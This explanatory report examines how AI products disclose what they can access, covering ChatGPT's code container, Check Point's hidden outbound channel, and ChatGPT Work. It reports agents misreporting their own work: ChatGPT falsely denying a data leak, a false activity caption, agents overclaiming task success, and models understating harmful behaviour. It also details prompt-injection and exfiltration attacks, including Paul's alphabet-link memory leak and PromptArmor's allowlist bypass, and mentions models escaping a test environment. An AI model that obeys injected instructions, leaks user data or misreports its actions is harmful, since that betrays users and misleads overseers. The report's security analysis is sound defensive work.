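# Public disclosure of what deployed AI systems can access and do

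## What an AI product can reach, and who needs to know

Companies that make AI products publish some information about what those products can access and do, such as whether ChatGPT can sign in to a website or whether Claude can send data out of the environment where it runs code. This information appears in help pages, launch announcements and system cards (developers' reports on the evaluations, risks and safeguards of a model or product). These disclosures have more to cover than they used to. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). At first it only returned text, but it can now run programs, browse the web, remember earlier conversations, work inside a user's email account and pay for things. Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, can do many of the same things.

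### Model and system

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including its tools, memory, permissions and settings. A tool is a defined operation the model can call, such as "search messages" or "download file".

Suppose someone wants a restaurant for a group dinner. In a plain chat window, the model can suggest places it learned about in training, and the worst outcome is a bad suggestion. The same model, with the same weights, can do more in a product that has a browser, a code environment and an email connector. A connector lets an AI product read or act in an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack, with the user's authority. With these tools, the system can find the thread in which the friends proposed dates, run a short program to see which date suits most of them, look up free tables and email everyone the plan. This makes it an agent, an AI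 system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, with limited human involvement. It could also email something private to the wrong person.

What differs is the affordances. An affordance is something a deployed system can act on or through, such as the internet, a file store, a code environment or a user's email account. The word's use in AI auditing goes back at least to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on AI evaluation. They defined available affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has, and used the idea to split "capability" into three:

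- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the sum if it can browse to an online calculator.

Giving a system internet access does not change its absolute capabilities, but it expands its contextual and reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances, even when the model stays the same. Their concern was catastrophic risk, but the distinction applies equally to smaller harms, such as a leaked password.

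### The main affordances

How much an affordance matters in practice depends on whether it is on by default, whether the system can only read or also write, who approves an action, and where data can go. These details vary a good deal, even between products from the same company. Permission scope is the usual term for the extent of the access granted, such as reading email but not sending it.

Network access lets a system fetch data from the internet and send data to it. Claude's chat product runs code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where code can reach other systems only by permitted routes. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, network access on individual plans is on by default but limited to an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, most of which are sites that distribute software packages. New Enterprise customers start with network access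 off, and their administrators can expand it in steps, up to the whole internet except for a legal blocklist. Anthropic notes that even with network access off, data can still travel through connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI products to outside tools and data.

How much an AI product can reach by running code depends largely on whose computer it uses. Claude's chat product runs code on Anthropic's machines. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, runs commands on the user's computer, and its sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the user turns the sandbox on, it confines shell commands but not Claude's file tools or any MCP servers.

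Someone who uploads a spreadsheet to a chat shares only that file. Claude Code, by contrast, starts with no file restrictions. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that a command the user approves can therefore reach protected university data or authentication keys. It lists assuming that the sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake.

Persistent memory is information about a user or task that the system keeps and uses in later conversations. ChatGPT's memory draws on all past conversations unless the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Depending on plan and region, it can also draw on stored files and content from connected services such as Gmail, per OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In the 2026 version, the system updates memories automatically, without anyone approving individual entries, according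 to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. ChatGPT may also include remembered details in the search queries it sends to the web, so those details can leave the product.

Connected accounts are off until the user links them. OpenAI calls its connectors "apps", and its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels of approval, from strictest to loosest: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". "Allow low-risk actions" seems to be the default, since it applies unless another setting overrides it. Sending a message, deleting a file or changing who can see a document may need extra review.

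OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that these settings change only when ChatGPT asks before using the access an app already has. They do not limit that access, and to remove it the user has to disconnect the account. A connected app may also receive relevant parts of the user's conversations and memories. Some connectors have a narrow scope from the start. For example, The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* reports that ChatGPT can see balances and transactions in a linked bank account but cannot move money.

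An AI product that controls a browser or computer has broader access, because it uses the same buttons a person would. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine at OpenAI and by default asks before it visits a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Once the user signs in to a site, the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. A service can limit a connector to reading, but a signed-in session can generally do anything the user can do on that site, so the AI product's own confirmations have to limit what it does. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a separate plugin that reads the screen, clicks and types in desktop programs the user allows.

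Scheduled tasks let an AI product act without the user present. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can run at a set time or when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email, and event-triggered tasks can run up to 720 times a day across an account. If an action needs approval, the task waits for it. Users normally create these tasks themselves, but linking a financial account may create a weekly finances update without the user requesting it.

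Spending currently has the tightest approval rule of the eight. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for US Pro subscribers, gives Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, a payment token instead of the card details. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Steele (2026) says in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the goal is for agents to have more control eventually.

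### Why the combination matters

An AI product can be dangerous even when each of its listed affordances looks harmless on its own. The reason is prompt injection, an attack in which the system follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains that the user's request, the web page and the email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions came from whom (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

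OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since retired, describes an attack on an agent that is checking a user's calendar and email while looking for a restaurant for a group dinner. On a website, the agent reads a comment in which an attacker instructs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. The attack fails if the agent can't read the email containing the code, can't read the website containing the instruction, or can't send data out.

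Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single email tool with permission to send can supply all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the tool can forward its contents.

It is often hard to recognise that an AI product's features can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* recounts a leak that Ayush Paul found in ordinary Claude chat in July 2026. Claude had memories of the user and a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic had anticipated that a hostile page might contain instructions to add the user's secrets to a web address and visit it, so it had restricted the tool to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. But the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link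 for each letter of the alphabet and a notice instructing AI assistants to spell out their user's name by clicking through. He got the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of page requests. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Most readers would not have seen either "remembers past chats" or "can open web pages" as an ability to send personal data to strangers.

Allowlists can fail in a similar way. The security firm PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through Anthropic's own domain, which was on the approved list. The attack uploaded the files to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled.

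Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three elements, usually the ability to send data out. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode does roughly that. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads for analysis. It does not stop malicious text from reaching the model or change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison welcomed the feature but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attack of this kind.

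Some evidence suggests that better defences could make it unnecessary to remove capabilities in this way. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in "auto mode". Anthropic says that in this mode a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any classifier could catch a harmless-looking software package that steals data once installed. The 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, all aimed at coding agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that read email from strangers.

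### Who needs to know

Users need to know what a feature can access and do before they turn it on, so that they can give meaningful consent. OpenAI labels certain network features "Elevated Risk", and the Codex settings screen explains what changes and what risks follow. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some of those risks.

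Asking for approval at each step is a poor substitute for telling people in advance. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers did a coding session in which one permission prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. Anthropic had a product to promote, and paid testers may take less care than people working with their own files. Even so, such a low refusal rate makes it hard to argue that clicking "Allow" amounts to informed consent.

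Researchers need enough detail to test the product as shipped, including its tools, its default settings and the date they applied. Testing the model alone can miss abilities it has in the product. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no hacking skills of its own may acquire some if its standing instructions include the manual for a hacking tool. Dates matter because access changes quickly. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited tasks to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August 2026. Safety tests from before that day therefore examined a browser that could not sign in to users' accounts.

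Regulators need to judge how much risk a product carries, and they can't do that from knowledge of the model alone. In the Apollo framework, absolute capabilities and affordances vary independently, and an increase in either calls for more auditing. The framework also treats the number of people a system reaches as an affordance, so a payment feature calls for more auditing when 1.2 billion people can use it than when it is limited to one subscription tier in one country. Regulators therefore need to know which affordances exist, who has them and when they change, preferably in a form that allows comparison between companies (several proposals for a standard list exist).

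The websites an agent visits, the shops it buys from and the people whose messages are in the user's inbox are third parties who never agreed to its use. A website first needs to know whether a person or an agent is acting, and whose agent it is. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current agent for longer tasks, cryptographically signs its requests so that sites can verify that they come from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Steele notes that some retailers ban agents, and these retailers would use such information to keep them out. However, the signature does not show what the user authorised.

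### Three questions

There are three questions to ask about the disclosure of any affordance in any product. Did the company state the access publicly, where people who were not yet customers could read it? Was the statement true at the time for the plan in question? Could an outsider check it without the company's help?

Public information about what an AI product can access may be contradictory, incomplete or impossible for users to check. Anthropic's help page on file creation lists the network default for its Team plan as off in one place and as on for package sites in another. At most one of these is true of a given new account. A customer who opens a Team account can look at the switch, then try a connection from inside the sandbox to see whether the switch works. OpenAI says the memory summary ChatGPT shows users may omit things the system remembers, and users have no way to list what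 is missing. They also can't verify OpenAI's assurance that the model never sees a password typed into the cloud browser's sign-in form. The assurance may well be true, but the browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so only OpenAI can check.

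## ChatGPT's code environment: unannounced powers and a limit that failed

ChatGPT has been able to write and run code since 2023, through a feature OpenAI first called Code Interpreter and later Advanced Data Analysis. When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, for example, the model writes a short program, which runs in a container, a sandboxed Linux environment hosted by OpenAI. In early 2026, outsiders published two investigations of this environment. One found that it could do a good deal more than OpenAI had announced. The other found that data could leave it, although OpenAI had described it as unable to make direct outbound requests.

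### New abilities without an announcement

*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 26 January 2026) described four changes. ChatGPT could now run commands directly in Bash, the command language of most Linux systems. It could run programs in ten languages besides Python: JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++. It could install packages (ready-made pieces of software) from the main public collections for Python and JavaScript. It could also find a file on the web and save it into the container.

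Direct Bash access was partly a convenience, because Python code in the container could already run shell commands. Package installation and downloads changed more, because they bring outside material, including programs written by strangers, into a container that may also hold the user's files.

Willison was delighted with the upgrade but annoyed that he could find no documentation of it. He guessed that it had arrived in the previous few months.

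### How Willison found out

Willison came across the new abilities by accident. He had asked GPT-5.2 Thinking, a ChatGPT model at the time, to show air quality in Los Angeles over twenty years. ChatGPT displays a summary of the model's reasoning while it works, and in that summary he saw a plan to fetch a spreadsheet with something called "container.download", a name he didn't recognize. Such a line is weak evidence on its own, since a model can refer to a tool that doesn't exist. The transcript Willison shared didn't include the reasoning, so he had to publish a screenshot of it.

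Next, Willison told ChatGPT not to run any searches and asked it what the tool was. ChatGPT answered that the tool takes a public web address and a file path, fetches the file and saves it at that path. Without searches, the model was not repeating a web page, but it could still have made up the answer, because the name "container.download" roughly suggests what the tool does. The list of inputs was useful because he could test it.

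Willison got better evidence by having ChatGPT run test commands. He told it to install a fun package from npm, the JavaScript package registry, and demonstrate it. ChatGPT chose cowsay, which draws a talking cow in text. The first attempt left no sign of the installed files, so ChatGPT ran the command again, and the log recorded 41 packages added in two seconds. In the same session, he had it run "Hello, world" programs in the other languages.

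He read these results in the Activity panel, a sidebar that shows the commands and their output. He reasoned that ChatGPT might falsely claim in the main window to have run Bash, but it couldn't fake the logs in the panel. That is right if the panel shows what the container really returned. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. A successful command shows that an ability exists in one account on one day, but not who else has it or whether OpenAI means to keep it.

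Willison checked the download tool without relying on OpenAI's display by having ChatGPT fetch a file from a server whose logs he could read. The log recorded a request labelled "ChatGPT-User" from an address in Microsoft's cloud in Des Moines, Iowa. Anyone can put that label on a request, but this one was for the file he had just asked ChatGPT to fetch, so another explanation is unlikely. The log could not show which part of OpenAI's system had sent the request.

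This mattered because the container blocked all general web requests from Python and other user code, as Willison (2026) reported in a short companion note, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*. Downloads went through the separate tool. To find out how packages got in, he had ChatGPT explore its own environment. It found settings that directed the package installers to an internal OpenAI proxy, which fetches approved material on the container's behalf. One setting had the value "caas_packages_only", which suggests a deliberate policy of allowing packages and blocking everything else. Other settings pointed to collections for Rust and Docker, although neither was installed. Willison took those as a possible hint of future features, which is as much as the settings can support.

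Early on he suspected that he was using a preview that other people didn't have. He repeated some of the experiments in a free ChatGPT account and found the same features, so they weren't limited to paying customers. A gradual rollout could still have happened to include both accounts.

### The safeguard on downloads

As with Claude's tool for opening web pages, a prompt injection might get the model to leak private information by writing it into the address of a "download". Willison tried to have ChatGPT build such an address. The download tool refused, with an error saying the address had not been "viewed in conversation before", a rule he recognised from Claude's tool. He also tried ChatGPT's separate browsing tool, where a short constructed address got through but a filter blocked a longer one containing earlier parts of the conversation.

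Willison concluded that the arrangement was probably safe, but wondered whether it would hold against a seasoned security researcher. Six months later, Ayush Paul got around the similar rule in Claude with his alphabet of links. ChatGPT's version may not have the same gap, but Willison made only a few attempts to get past it, and their failure doesn't show that others would fail.

### What OpenAI had published

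OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) contain no entry about Bash, the new languages, package installation or the download tool between 22 September 2025 and 30 October 2026. The only entry for 26 January, the day of Willison's post, is about search answers in voice mode. The notes for the same period do include small changes, such as a keyboard shortcut that opens search results in a new tab and a Snake game that some users will see while their images are being made. Perhaps OpenAI omitted the container changes because it thinks of release notes as news about features that people choose, and users don't choose the container.

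OpenAI's current help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes an environment that runs Python in a notebook. It does not mention Bash, other languages, packages or downloads. It says the Python environment "cannot make external web requests or API calls" and advises anyone who needs outside data to upload it or connect a source. This matches Willison's tests of what Python code can do. But the page omits that ChatGPT has another tool for bringing files in, so a company administrator could reasonably conclude from the page that nothing enters the container unless an employee puts it there.

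OpenAI does disclose the download ability, but indirectly. It lists file downloads among the things that Lockdown Mode turns off, which implies that ChatGPT can download files when the setting is off. The diagram in OpenAI's 13 February 2026 announcement of Lockdown Mode also shows "Download Files" as one of ChatGPT's connections. Someone who wants to know what the ordinary product can do would have to read about a setting they may have no reason to turn on.

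OpenAI has handled disclosure better before, by showing users a warning when they needed it. In December 2024, Willison tried a new button that ran Python in Canvas, ChatGPT's panel for writing and coding. The code ran in the user's browser instead of OpenAI's container, and it could reach the network. Before the code first ran, a dialog warned him that Python in Canvas "can make network requests and interact with external systems" and asked him to review the code.

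Package installation may since have disappeared, again without an announcement. On 30 August, Willison (2026) wrote in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that it "doesn't seem to work any more" in ordinary chat, where the container's proxy blocked it. Code in ChatGPT Work, by contrast, could reach the open internet by default. Willison wished for better changelogs. The release notes have no entry about a withdrawal either. Without a statement from OpenAI, an outsider whose installation fails can't tell a policy change from a fault.

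### The limit that failed

OpenAI described the code environment as secure and unable to generate direct outbound network requests. A second investigation, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published on 30 March 2026 by Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, showed that data could get out anyway. The environment blocked ordinary attempts to connect to the internet, but one background network service had stayed open, and the researchers used it to send data to a server they controlled.

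ChatGPT had two legitimate ways to contact outside services in this setting, and OpenAI had put controls on both. The web search tool had protections against leaking chat content in a query. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that other people set up with their own instructions and files, could send data to an outside service, but the user first saw the data and its destination and could refuse. Check Point Research found a path that bypassed both controls and triggered no warning or request for approval.

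The researchers demonstrated it with a custom GPT that played a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, described symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. ChatGPT gave a medical assessment, and the conversation looked normal. Meanwhile, the test server received the patient's identity and the assessment. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not, and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

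Check Point Research staged this demonstration with its own GPT, which shows that the attack was possible but not that it happened to anyone. A user who pasted a malicious prompt into an ordinary chat, perhaps from a web page of productivity tips, would have been exposed in the same way. Check Point Research could also send commands into the container through the same opening and run them without the commands or their results appearing in the chat, which bypassed the model's safety checks.

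The flaw also undermined a second assurance, that people who build custom GPTs can't read other users' conversations with those GPTs. A builder who knew about the flaw could have received selected parts of those conversations.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and the fix was complete on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use but did not say who had looked for it. Users would have seen no sign of a leak, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody exploited the problem. OpenAI is better placed to know whether anyone did, if it kept the relevant records.

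OpenAI's release notes for 20 February announce a longer context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) but do not mention the fix. A week earlier, the company had announced Lockdown Mode to reduce the risk of this kind of leak. Its list of disabled features did not include running code on user-uploaded files, so the leak may still have been possible in Lockdown Mode until the fix arrived, though no one has published a test.

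OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under evaluation had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like ChatGPT's code environment, the test environment was less isolated than OpenAI had believed.

### Omission and false assurance

The three questions about disclosure give different answers for each ability:

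| Ability or limit | Did OpenAI state it publicly? | Was the statement true? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash and ten more languages | Not in the release notes or on the data analysis page | No statement to judge | Yes, by running a command |
| Package installation | No, and no notice of its apparent withdrawal | No statement to judge | Yes, while it worked |
| File downloads | Indirectly, in material on Lockdown Mode | Yes | Yes, with a server of one's own |
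| No direct outbound requests from code | Yes | For ordinary connections, yes; as a promise that data stays inside, no, until 20 February 2026 | Only in part |

OpenAI could have documented the package proxy and the download tool with almost no effort, since its own staff had built them. No one is known to have been harmed by the omission, but it left administrators and security researchers with an outdated understanding of the product.

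A disclosure rule would not have prevented the false assurance, because OpenAI presumably believed what it wrote. The assurance was also more dangerous for users than silence, because it gave people who might have hesitated to upload medical results a reason to go ahead. According to Check Point Research, the model also operated on the assumption that the environment could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer as something to resist or to ask the user about.

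OpenAI can claim good faith only up to the point when it discovered the problem. It did so before the researchers reported it, though they do not say when. From then until 20 February, the company was telling users that the environment was closed when it had reason to know otherwise. Security teams normally keep a flaw quiet until they have fixed it, because an early announcement helps attackers, and that seems a fair defence for those weeks. It is harder to see why OpenAI's release notes still did not mention the flaw eight months later.

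OpenAI could also improve the wording of its current data analysis page, which uses an unqualified "cannot". OpenAI is more careful on its Lockdown Mode page, where it says the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and names newly discovered techniques as one remaining risk. A similar sentence about the code environment would have been true throughout February, but it would have reassured fewer people, which may be why companies prefer "cannot".

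Willison's tests illustrate how hard it is to verify that a system cannot do something. On 26 January, more than three weeks before the fix was complete, he examined the container's network access and found general outbound access blocked. The flaw may well have been open at the time, but he had no way of knowing, because failed attempts show only that those attempts didn't work. A single success proves that a system can do something, so an ordinary customer can confirm in under a minute that ChatGPT runs Bash. It took specialists to test whether data could leave the container, and they found that it could.

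### What a model's account of its own access is worth

Asking an AI product what it can access is the obvious way to find out, but it doesn't always work. In January, ChatGPT described the download tool correctly, and Willison's experiments confirmed this. In the doctor demonstration, asking failed completely, on a question that mattered far more to the user.

The likely reason is that the two answers drew on different information. Developers normally give a model a written definition of each tool it can call, so it can consult that text when asked about a tool. It would have no comparable description of every background service in the container. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, the model could rely only on the general assumption that the environment was closed, which OpenAI shared. Its denial therefore gave a user who had already read OpenAI's help page no independent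 confirmation.

Models also get the documented limits wrong. A user's July 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, describes ChatGPT repeatedly trying to fetch web pages from the code environment, which has no internet access, before turning to its search tool. In one case it tried to read Apple's developer documentation, and the request failed before any data arrived. The Activity panel still displayed "Accessed Apple documentation JSON via curl" (curl is a program for fetching web addresses). A second user followed the steps and saw the same errors.

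Two forum users are a small sample, but the case narrows Willison's advice about the panel. The recorded output of the command was accurate and the caption above it was false, so anyone checking what ChatGPT did has to read the output itself. The log in this report also contains a Bash command, so ChatGPT could still run Bash commands in July.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) is a benchmark that measures this kind of misreporting. It gives a model the record of a failed tool call and scores whether the model acknowledges in its final answer what it did not observe. For instance, a model shouldn't say "I verified the page" if the browser timed out. Every model gets the same failure and the same missing evidence, so the score reflects honesty about the result and not skill in avoiding the failure.

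*CURA* (2026) compared what two computer-using agents reported with what they had done on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks and claimed success on 331, and 80.7% of those claims were true. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113, and only 44.9% of its claims of success were true. But the weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, although it left 71 tasks unsolved. These results show that users can't assume one agent's reports are as reliable as another's. With only two agents, from different developers, the comparison can't establish that more capable systems are generally less likely to report failure.

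Predictions about the model's own conduct are less accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as whether they would misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and asked them to predict the results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect. Showing models the exact test items raised it to 0.24. When models saw the items but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, so they seemed to have no special knowledge of themselves. When asked about themselves, they also gave more flattering answers and understated harmful behaviour.

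*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same weakness. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict whether an edit to a school-level maths problem would change their answer. Both answered no, but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622.

None of these studies asked models which networks or accounts they could reach, so their numbers don't apply directly to questions about access. Those questions may be easier in one respect, since the model can read its tool definitions. But the doctor demonstration fits the pattern Blandfort found fairly well. ChatGPT gave the answer one would expect from a typical assistant in a properly sealed container, which was also the answer that made the product look best.

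Better training would probably not have helped. Blandfort found that fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record can teach it narrow predictions, but that the gains do not transfer broadly and the training changes the behaviour being predicted. The problem in February was more basic, because the model had no information about the traffic leaving its container. To answer the user correctly, it would have needed a record of that traffic from OpenAI, and if the record had left out the forgotten service, the model would have given the same denial.

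## ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT's memory: a product mapped from outside

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, is an agent for office tasks. The user asks for a finished piece of work, such as a slide deck or an analysis of last month's budget. The system collects material from connected accounts, runs code and browses the web, and may work for hours. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), contains many examples of what people produced with it but little about how it works.

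Two outsiders tried to work out the rest. Shlok published a reconstruction, *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026), in the newsletter Latent Space in August. Willison, who had tested ChatGPT's code environment in January, published his own on 30 August. Their findings matter to more people than Work's current subscribers because, according to Shlok, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has confirmed that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026. Work's design would then become the default for about a billion people.

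### Cloud and desktop versions

On the web and on phones, Work runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts. In the desktop app, it can also run on the user's own machine, with access to local files and programs. The day after launch, OpenAI explained that cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop app and that local files stayed on the computer. Willison (2026) quoted this explanation as a failed attempt to clarify the product. By August it was out of date, as Shlok found that the desktop app had a cloud mode that synchronised with the web and phone versions.

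It was also unclear who could use Work. OpenAI announced that the desktop version was available on every plan, including Free. Seven weeks later, Willison wrote that both versions required a subscription of at least $20 a month. OpenAI may have changed the terms in between, or Willison may have been wrong about the desktop version.

Both men focused on the cloud version. It runs on Codex's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and each task runs inside an isolated virtual machine. Shlok found that Pro subscribers got eight processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk.

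### How the outsiders worked

Shlok spent a few days exploring Work with Codex as his assistant, and he linked the conversations behind his claims so readers could check them. Some of his findings are direct observations, but others, especially about where the system keeps its data, seem to rest partly on what the agents told him.

Willison wanted to know what Work could do that ordinary Chat could not. OpenAI advised using Chat for an answer and Work for a task with a clear outcome. He found this almost useless because he had been using Chat for such tasks for years. After a lot of experimenting, he identified seven differences, including internet access for code, a browser, persistent files and sub-agents (further model sessions that the agent assigns parts of a task).

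Willison also described on X how he asked Work to build a website listing all its tools. He called the site the product's "Missing Manual". The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a machine-written summary of his post, gives totals of 223 tools, including six from Willison's own MCP plugins, and 44 skills. A skill is a set of instructions for the agent, sometimes with templates or scripts, for doing a particular kind of work. One skill gives detailed instructions for operating the browser.

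This list deserves some trust because it draws on the same kind of tool definitions that let ChatGPT describe its download tool correctly in January. Willison could recognise the six tools he had added, but he had no official list to check the other 217 against. The total also depends on what counts as a tool. A summary posted with a copy of Willison's announcement adds nine "orchestration controls", for 232. Someone with different plugins would get a different total. The count is also a poor measure of risk, since one tool that sends email matters more than a dozen that format slides.

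### What Work can reach

| Affordance | What it allows | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Code environment with internet access | Running programs, installing software and contacting outside sites, apparently any site by default | Found by testing: Willison |
| Hosted browser | Reading pages, clicking and filling in forms | Documented: OpenAI |
| Logins kept between tasks | Reusing a signed-in session in later tasks | Found by testing: Shlok. Documented later: OpenAI |
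| Persistent files | Opening and changing files from other tasks | Found by testing: Willison and Shlok |
| Sub-agents | Running further model sessions on parts of a task | Found by testing: Willison |
| Scheduled tasks | Acting at a set time or after an event | Documented: OpenAI |
| Website publishing | Building a site and putting it online | Documented: OpenAI |
| Plugins | Reading and acting in outside services | Documented: OpenAI |
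| Suggested tasks | Using calendar and email to propose work before the user asks | Found by testing: Shlok |
| Search of past conversations | Retrieving passages from earlier chats and tasks | Found by testing: Shlok |
| Full set of 223 tools and 44 skills | Varies by tool | Reported by the agent about itself: The AI Wire |

The largest change from ordinary Chat is that code run in Work can connect to the internet, which Chat's container blocks. Work can copy a software project from GitHub, install its dependencies and use it to contact other websites. A list of permitted domains can restrict this access, but the default appeared to Willison to allow every domain.

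OpenAI chose the opposite default for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud tasks have full internet access only while setup scripts run. The agent then works offline unless the user changes the setting, because of "elevated security and safety risks" such as prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets. So OpenAI keeps programmers' agents offline by default and apparently lets office workers' agents contact any site, although office workers probably connect more private accounts and know less about prompt injection. There may be a good reason, since many office tasks need the web and Work may have other protections, but the launch announcement does not give one. It mentions network access only as a setting that an organisation's administrators can configure.

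Persistent files create a less obvious risk. Each task has its own working folder, and Willison had accumulated 171 of them. As far as he could tell, all running tasks shared the same storage, and a change in one was immediately visible in the others. Shlok found that the agent did not look through other tasks' folders on its own, but found and modified files there when he told it to.

Tasks therefore stay separate only through the agent's habit, which an instruction can override. Suppose an accountant uses Work for two clients, and the agent, while working for one, reads a web page with a hidden instruction to open the other's folder. If the agent obeys, it can access those files, and its code environment is connected to the internet. Neither Shlok nor Willison reported trying such an attack, and a well-trained model might refuse. Shlok saw the separation between tasks as a deliberate guardrail.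 That view is more convincing for conversations, memory and the Library (ChatGPT's central store of a user's files), because OpenAI keeps these off the agent's computer and the agent can reach them only through dedicated tools.

The browser also runs apart from the agent's computer. The agent uses tool calls to click, type and scroll, and users on the web and desktop can replay what it did or take over. Willison had the agent run a small script inside a page to extract the headings. The agent can attempt a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, but Shlok found that it needed the user's permission and had instructions not to disguise itself to get past a site's defences.

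Shlok also signed in to Google in one task and found that a new task was already signed in. This is hard to reconcile with the July version of OpenAI's help page, which still limited the browser to public pages, and with the reported arrival of sign-in on 25 August. Shlok wrote about three weeks after launch, and an example in his article is dated 31 July, so he seems to have had a lasting login weeks before OpenAI documented one.

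OpenAI may have been testing the feature on some accounts. Or the July page may have described only what the agent could do by itself, since the user could take over the live browser and type a password. Either way, someone who relied on the page would have concluded that Work's browser could not be signed in to a user's Google account. Researchers who tested the browser before 25 August can't safely assume it had no such access.

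A milder example of a statement that failed a test is OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins during a conversation. The directory held more than 1,000 plugins, but when Shlok asked for flights and hotels, Work searched the web and did not suggest any of the travel plugins he had not installed. It made no suggestion even when he named Expedia. This probably harmed nobody, and OpenAI may just have been slow to release the feature.

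Work was more proactive with suggested tasks. When Shlok opened a new conversation, it offered to prepare him for an upcoming call. It had already noticed the event and used his calendar, Gmail and interests stored in ChatGPT's memory to write the task. He was delighted with the result. Nothing ran until he sent the prompt, but the system had already used his accounts to write it. He had connected those accounts himself, so this fits OpenAI's assurance that users decide what ChatGPT can access. But someone who connects Gmail to ask an occasional question may not expect the system to look through it between questions.

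Website publishing is better documented. Given a one-sentence prompt, Work researched where in London to find a medieval Christian image of a pelican feeding its young with its own blood, then built a site listing 28 locations. Such sites can store data and run programs on servers belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. They are private by default, according to Willison, and the owner can share them. The launch announcement doesn't address whether the agent can make a site public without asking, which is the important question for privacy.

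### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory now has three main parts, which give the user quite different amounts of control. Saved notes are individual facts ChatGPT records. The profile is a summary ChatGPT writes from past conversations. The search tool retrieves passages from those conversations.

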